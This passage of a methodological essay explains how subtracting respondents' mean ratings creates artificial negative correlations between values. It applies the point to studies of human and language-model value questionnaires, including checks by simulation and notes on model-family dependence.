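5. Repeat the calculations on simulated respondents whose values are independent.

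The simulation is necessary because the baseline assumes that all the values have the same variance. Suppose four independent values have variances of 4, 4, 1 and 1. After subtraction, the two values with variance 4 correlate at −0.52, the two with variance 1 at +0.11, and a mixed pair at −0.36. Someone who compared these figures with the baseline of −0.33 might report that the first pair conflict and the second pair support each other, though none of the values are related.

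She can easily create independent respondents by shuffling each value's ratings among the real respondents. Each value keeps its average, spread and any crowding at the top of the scale, but loses its connection with the others. Shuffling also removes the shared level, the tendency of some respondents to rate everything higher than others do. That level adds to the spread of every value and can hide how unequal the rest of the variation is, so she should also run a version that adds independent variation in each value to a shared level. A thousand runs give a range of correlations for each pair of values, and a real correlation outside that range needs an explanation other than the fixed total.

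If a respondent always picks the value it rated higher, and no ratings tie, its choices and its ranked ratings give identical correlations. This is because each value beats every value rated below it in both presentation orders, so its number of wins is twice the number of values below it. If the correlations differ when no ratings tie, something other than the ratings is affecting the choices.

Random choices also produce the baseline result on average, because each contest adds a win to one value and a loss to another. A result at the baseline may therefore mean only that the probe measured nothing. To rule this out, the researcher can score each value twice, using separate halves of the questions, and check that the two scores agree.

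### Four ways to normalise

Researchers most often normalise ratings by subtracting the respondent's mean. They can also divide the result by the respondent's standard deviation to get *z-scores*, or convert the ratings to ranks or to shares of the respondent's total. The table applies all four methods to three invented respondents, who rate honesty, kindness, fairness and ambition in that order.

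| Respondent | Ratings | Minus the mean | z-scores | Rank points | Shares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5, 5, 4 | +1, 0, 0, −1 | +1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 | 4, 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 30, 25, 25, 20 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 1 | +1, 0, 0, −1 | +1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 | 4, 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 37.5, 25, 25, 12.5 |
| C | 6, 4, 4, 2 | +2, 0, 0, −2 | +1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 | 4, 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 37.5, 25, 25, 12.5 |

Subtraction makes A and B identical but keeps C's larger gaps. Shares make B and C identical, because C's ratings are twice B's. Z-scores and ranks each make all three respondents look the same. All four methods fix the total, so none of them avoids the baseline.

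Shares suit quantities with a true zero, such as money or time, but a rating scale's numbering is arbitrary. If the researcher renumbers the scale to run from 0 to 5, B's share for honesty rises from 37.5% to 50%, although B's answers haven't changed. Z-scores have the opposite weakness to subtraction, since they give small differences as much weight as large ones. A respondent who answers 6, 6, 6, 5 gets a z-score of −1.7 for the last value, lower than C's score for ambition. If all the ratings are 6, the z-scores are undefined because the ratings don't vary.

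Subtracting each respondent's average is therefore best for the main comparison, with ranks as the match for the forced choices. Abdi also mentions *double centring*, which subtracts each value's average as well. This makes no difference here, because correlations don't depend on the values' averages.

No method can correct ratings that are stuck at the top of the scale. If every respondent gives honesty and kindness a 6, the raw correlation is undefined. Subtracting each respondent's mean rating makes both scores equal to 6 minus that mean, so they correlate at +1.

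### A real opposition with a positive correlation

In the following invented case, honesty and accuracy are on one side of a conflict, and kindness and tact are on the other. Each respondent's rating for value $i$ is

$$x_i = g + s_i d + e_i.$$

The shared level $g$ raises or lowers all four ratings together and has a variance of 1. The opposition $d$ has a variance of 0.5 and enters with $s_i = +1$ for honesty and accuracy and $s_i = -1$ for kindness and tact, so a change in $d$ that raises one pair of ratings lowers the other. The noise $e_i$ is separate for each value and has a variance of 0.5.

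Each rating has a total variance of 2. For honesty and kindness, the shared level contributes +1 to the covariance and the opposition contributes −0.5, so the covariance is +0.5 and the correlation is +0.25. Subtracting each respondent's mean removes the level but leaves the opposition, because the opposition cancels out of the mean. Each score then has a variance of 0.875, and the covariance is −0.625. The table also gives the correlations after removing $g$ directly, which is possible only in an invented case.

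| Pair | Raw ratings | Without the shared level | Ratings minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed (honesty and kindness) | +0.25 | −0.50 | −0.71 |
| Allied (honesty and accuracy) | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.43 |

The sign of the correlation is misleading in both formats, because it is positive in the raw ratings despite a real opposition and would be negative after normalisation even without one. If noise replaced $d$, every pair would correlate at +0.50 in the raw ratings and −0.33 after subtraction, which is the baseline for four values. The normalised ratings are evidence of an opposition because the opposed pair, at −0.71, is well below that baseline and the allied pair, at +0.43, is well above it.

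When all the values are equally variable and have the same average correlation with the others, a simple formula connects the two formats:

$$r_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{r_{\text{raw}} - \bar r}{1 - \bar r}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of one value's raw correlations with every value on the list, including its correlation of 1 with itself, which gives (1 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.5625. A normalised correlation is therefore negative whenever the raw one is below $\bar r$, and falls below the baseline whenever the raw one is lower than the average for other pairs. A correlation below the baseline shows that two values go together less than other pairs do, but not that one falls when the other rises.

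The normalised correlation also depends on which other values are on the list. Suppose the researcher adds four values that have the same shared level but no part in the conflict, with a noise variance of 1. The raw correlation between honesty and kindness stays at +0.25, but the normalised one weakens from −0.71 to −0.55. The −0.71 therefore overstates the opposition even if the shared level is pure response style, so a researcher shouldn't compare normalised correlations from questionnaires that cover different values.

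### Reading the results

| Raw ratings | Ratings minus the mean | Choices | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Below the baseline | Below the baseline | The values oppose each other across these respondents |
| Positive, similar to other pairs | At the baseline | At the baseline | The minus sign comes from the fixed total |
| Positive, but lower than other pairs | Below the baseline | Below the baseline | The values oppose each other relative to the rest; the sign depends on what the shared level means |
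| Near zero for all pairs | At the baseline | At the baseline | The values are unrelated, or the scores are mostly noise |
| Any pattern | Any pattern | Different from the ranked ratings | Position bias, indifference or a difference in context affects the choices |

A negative raw correlation is the strongest of these results, because a habit of agreeing with everything would make the correlation more positive. It can still come from differences between models if the researcher has pooled several, or from some respondents' habit of giving approved answers when people approve of only one of the two values.

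When a model's choices don't match its ranked ratings, the researcher can check each possible cause separately. If the model picks the same letter when the options are swapped, the cause is position bias. If mismatches occur mainly where two ratings are tied or close, the model is probably near indifference. If neither explains the mismatches, she should check whether both formats used the same statements and situations, as they did in the study by Chetvergov and colleagues.

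### What the shared level might be

In the four-value case, honesty and kindness correlate at +0.25 if the shared level is real regard for every value, so personas that care more about one tend to care more about the other. The correlation is −0.50 if the shared level is only a habit of agreeing. The ratings are identical in both cases, so we can't tell which explanation is right from any calculation on them.

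The same ratings could come from a model with no opposing force. If one cause raises honesty and accuracy, another raises kindness and tact, and the two causes correlate at +0.33, every correlation in the example stays the same. Whether to call this a conflict or two partly related groups of values depends on how one interprets the level.

Research on people hasn't settled the question either. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, notes that researchers routinely correct value ratings for their common component. Proposed explanations for this component include response style, social desirability and overall motivation, but none has been shown to be its only source. In Rudnev's simulations, either subtracting the mean or leaving it in could bias the results. Subtracting it tended to increase bias when the specific values were positively correlated with one another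 or with the common component.

In the five smaller of Borg and Bardi's six samples, the main dimension of the ratings accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation, and people's scores on it correlated with their average ratings at 0.978 or higher. Subtracting each person's average rating therefore removes almost exactly the largest difference between people. Borg and Bardi suggest that this difference partly reflects how far people let values guide their lives. They looked for links between average ratings and wellbeing, using questions such as whether people had a sense of direction in life, and concluded that the average can be meaningful. But someone who tends to give high ratings to values may also give favourable answers about their own life, so such links don't rule out response style.

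A researcher studying models can look for evidence without a rating scale by checking whether personas with higher average ratings also do more to support each value in written answers to situations where the values don't conflict. If they do, the shared level of their ratings is at least partly real.

### Why Schwartz recommends subtracting the mean

Schwartz's theory predicts that some values conflict, and the correction he recommends creates negative correlations by itself. He doesn't recommend using it to test the theory's structure, which would be circular.

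Schwartz gave two reasons in 2003 for subtracting each person's mean rating, which Borg and Bardi quote. He considered it "critical to correct for individual differences in use of the response scale", and he argued that the trade-off between relevant values is what influences people's behaviour. On this view, a person who rates security at 5 and everything else at 3 gives security a higher priority than someone who rates everything at 5. The GESIS scoring guide accordingly recommends subtraction for comparing the priorities of people or groups, and for correlating values with other variables. Borg and Bardi report that Schwartz later recommended raw scores for mapping how the values relate to one another.

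The theory also doesn't depend on negative correlations, since opposed values only have to correlate less than others.

Subtracting the mean does affect correlations with outside variables. Borg and Bardi discuss a review of 60 studies of personality and values. Agreeableness correlated with power at −0.57 in studies that subtracted the mean, but only at −0.25 in studies that didn't. Its correlation with benevolence was 0.59 in both groups. Each study used only one method, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Still, measuring power relative to the other values may account for most of the apparent strength of its link with agreeableness.

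Subtraction also assumes that the differences between people's ratings reflect how they would choose between values. In *On the relative importance of personal values*, Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues point out that the instruments used to validate the theory had people rate values independently rather than compare them directly. They used computerised paired comparisons to examine whether the two approaches match.

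### Value maps and missing minus signs

None of the AI studies described above includes the full comparison, and it is unclear whether any other study does. Saim and Jiang came close, but didn't report correlations among the three emotional strategies. Readers can still partly check some published results.

Pellert and colleagues provide a clear example of subtraction producing minus signs. They turned the 57 items of the revised Portrait Value Questionnaire into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measured how similar the lists were, without asking a model any questions. None of the similarities were negative, because the items share general features of language. They therefore subtracted the average embedding of all the items from each item's embedding.

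This is equivalent to subtracting a respondent's mean rating, with each position in the embedding treated as a respondent. The item scores at each position then add up to zero, so some correlations must be negative regardless of the items' content, and their presence isn't evidence that the texts express opposed values. The pattern of correlations is better evidence, because the corrected similarities between values explained 55% of the variation in the corresponding human data. Removing the shared level is also easier to justify here than with ratings, since many items begin with the same words.

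Rozen and colleagues studied correlations in models' own answers and compared each model's map of 19 values with a map based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The table gives the misfit (lower is better) for their six models and five prompts at a randomness setting of zero.

| Model | Questionnaire only | Value anchor | Demographic profile | Invented biography | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
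| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none | 0.16 | none | 0.31 | 0.23 |

At this setting, anchors gave the best fit for every model, though only barely for GPT-4. With the randomness setting at 0.7, demographic profiles did slightly better than anchors for Gemma 2 27B (0.15 against 0.17), and invented biographies did as well as anchors for GPT-4 (0.22). The models' rankings of the 19 values depended much less on the prompt, and most resembled the human ranking whichever kind of persona the model played. The main exception was GPT-4 without a persona, which ranked obedience to rules first and care for close others 18th. A model's ranking of its values is therefore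 a poor guide to how those values correlate.

Rozen and colleagues say that they subtracted each respondent's mean before ranking the values, but they describe no such step for the correlations. Their results contain evidence for both possibilities. Correlations could not be computed for Gemma 2 27B because its scores were constant, which suggests raw ratings, since subtracting the mean makes a constant rating vary whenever the respondent's mean does. But GPT-4, when given names, had five values exactly tied for first place, as if it had rated all five at 6 in every run. Rozen and colleagues still report a map for it, which is easier to explain if they used normalised scores. The five values would then correlate perfectly for the reason given earlier, whatever the model valued.

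The uncertainty matters little for the overall shape of the maps, because subtraction usually has little effect on which pairs of values correlate more than others. But a human-like map isn't evidence of negative correlations, because a model's 19 values could all correlate positively and still form the right circle.

The anchor prompts also impose a fixed total, because each one names a single emphasis from a list of 20. If a model raised only the anchored value's rating, and each anchor were used equally often, any two values would correlate at −1/19, or about −0.05, even in the raw ratings. With the 20 values combined into four groups of five, any two groups would correlate at −0.33. Comparing raw and normalised ratings can't detect this effect, because the fixed total is in the prompts and not in the scoring. A simulation can detect it if the simulated respondents only follow their anchors.

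In five of the six models, the ratings also fell smoothly with distance around the circle from the anchored value. The models therefore relate the values to one another in much the same way as people do, even if the size of the negative correlations depends on the prompts.

### Risk-taking in the psycho-lexical value system

Ye and colleagues' *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach* derives its values from text that models wrote, on the assumption that language has words for all important values. It found 123 values and grouped them into five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Across the 693 combinations of models and prompts, social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking.

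Ye and colleagues wrote an advice question for each of the 123 values and put every question to every respondent, instead of using a rating scale or a forced choice. One language model extracted the value-related statements from the answers, and another scored how far these supported or opposed each value. The researchers do not mention subtracting respondents' means, so the correlations seem to be negative without normalisation, the case in the first row of the table of readings.

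Ye and colleagues also scored the respondents on Schwartz's ten values and published the correlations between these scores and the five factors, which allow a rough check. If the ten scores had a fixed total and equal spreads, the ten correlations for each factor would add up to zero, but they add up to between +0.27 and +1.25. This is some evidence against a fixed total, though unequal spreads could also move the sums away from zero. The signs of the correlations are also too mixed to fit a strong habit of endorsing everything.

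Even without a fixed total, part of the apparent conflict between risk-taking and the rest comes from how the factor is defined. Of the 24 values in risk-taking, five count against it: stability, conformity, safety, comfort and tradition. Supporting safety therefore automatically lowers a respondent's risk-taking score. The correlations of −0.78 with Schwartz's security and −0.72 with his conformity are partly correlations between a value and its own reverse.

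The questions may also contribute. The instructions for writing them recommended dilemmas with a trade-off, such as whether to help others at great personal sacrifice. When a model advises a user to keep a safe job instead of starting a business, its answer can count both for security and against adventure. This resembles a forced choice, although a model can recommend a compromise. The prompts also resemble those of Rozen and colleagues, since one is a plain assistant prompt and each of the other 20 tells the model to want one particular thing.

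The five factors fit the data only loosely. They score 0.68 on a standard index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Schwartz's ten values score much lower, at 0.23, but the loose fit still makes the correlations between the five factors less reliable.

To test whether the conflict is real, a researcher could score risk-taking without its five reversed values and recalculate the correlations within each model. She could also add questions in which a user can be both adventurous and careful. If risk-taking scored this way still correlated negatively with rule-following on these questions, neither the definition of the factor nor the dilemmas would explain the correlation.

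### Few models, many of them related

The 693 respondents contain less information than their number suggests. Rows from the same model resemble one another, and so do rows with the same prompt. If $m$ models each answer under $p$ prompts, and two values are unrelated, the $mp$ rows are worth roughly

$$\frac{mp}{1 + (p-1)a^2 + (m-1)b^2}$$

independent rows. Here $a$ is the share of each value's variance that comes from differences between models, and $b$ is the share from differences between prompts. With 33 models, 21 prompts and, say, 40% of the variance from each source, 693 rows are worth about 74. Chance alone would then often produce correlations of up to ±0.23, compared with ±0.07 for 693 independent rows.

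This calculation still treats the 33 models as unrelated. Seven of them are different sizes of Qwen1.5, and another seven are Llama 2 or models built from it. If the Qwen models share a habit, such as combining cautious advice with appeals to evidence, the calculation counts that habit seven times. With one row per model, even a correlation across 33 unrelated models would have to reach about ±0.34 to be clearly different from zero, and across ten it would have to reach about ±0.63.

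A held-out test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ye and colleagues derived their factors from half of the data and measured the fit on the other half, so the same models appeared in both halves unless the split kept each model's rows together. A stricter test would derive the factors from some model families and check them on others.

Averaging the rows before normalising them leaves even fewer. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in six languages. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. The researchers grouped the figures under 61 ideological tags, such as "Free Market" or "Peace", and averaged the ratings for each tag in each language. From these averages they subtracted each tag's average across languages, then each language's average across tags.

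For every tag, the six languages' scores now add up to zero, so the average correlation between languages is about −0.2 if their spreads are similar. The strong correlations among English, French and Spanish are clearly above that baseline. But when three of the six languages agree this closely, the other three have to differ from them on average. A negative score for Chinese on a tag means that the models were less favourable in Chinese than in the other languages, after allowing for each language's general level, though they may still have described those figures favourably. The normalised scores can support only relative claims, and Buyl and colleagues generally word their findings that way.

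A researcher can account for related models by resampling whole families instead of single rows, and by repeating the analysis with each family left out in turn. If a negative correlation disappears when Qwen is left out, it describes Qwen rather than language models in general. To support a claim about one model, she needs more personas and more wordings of each question rather than more models.
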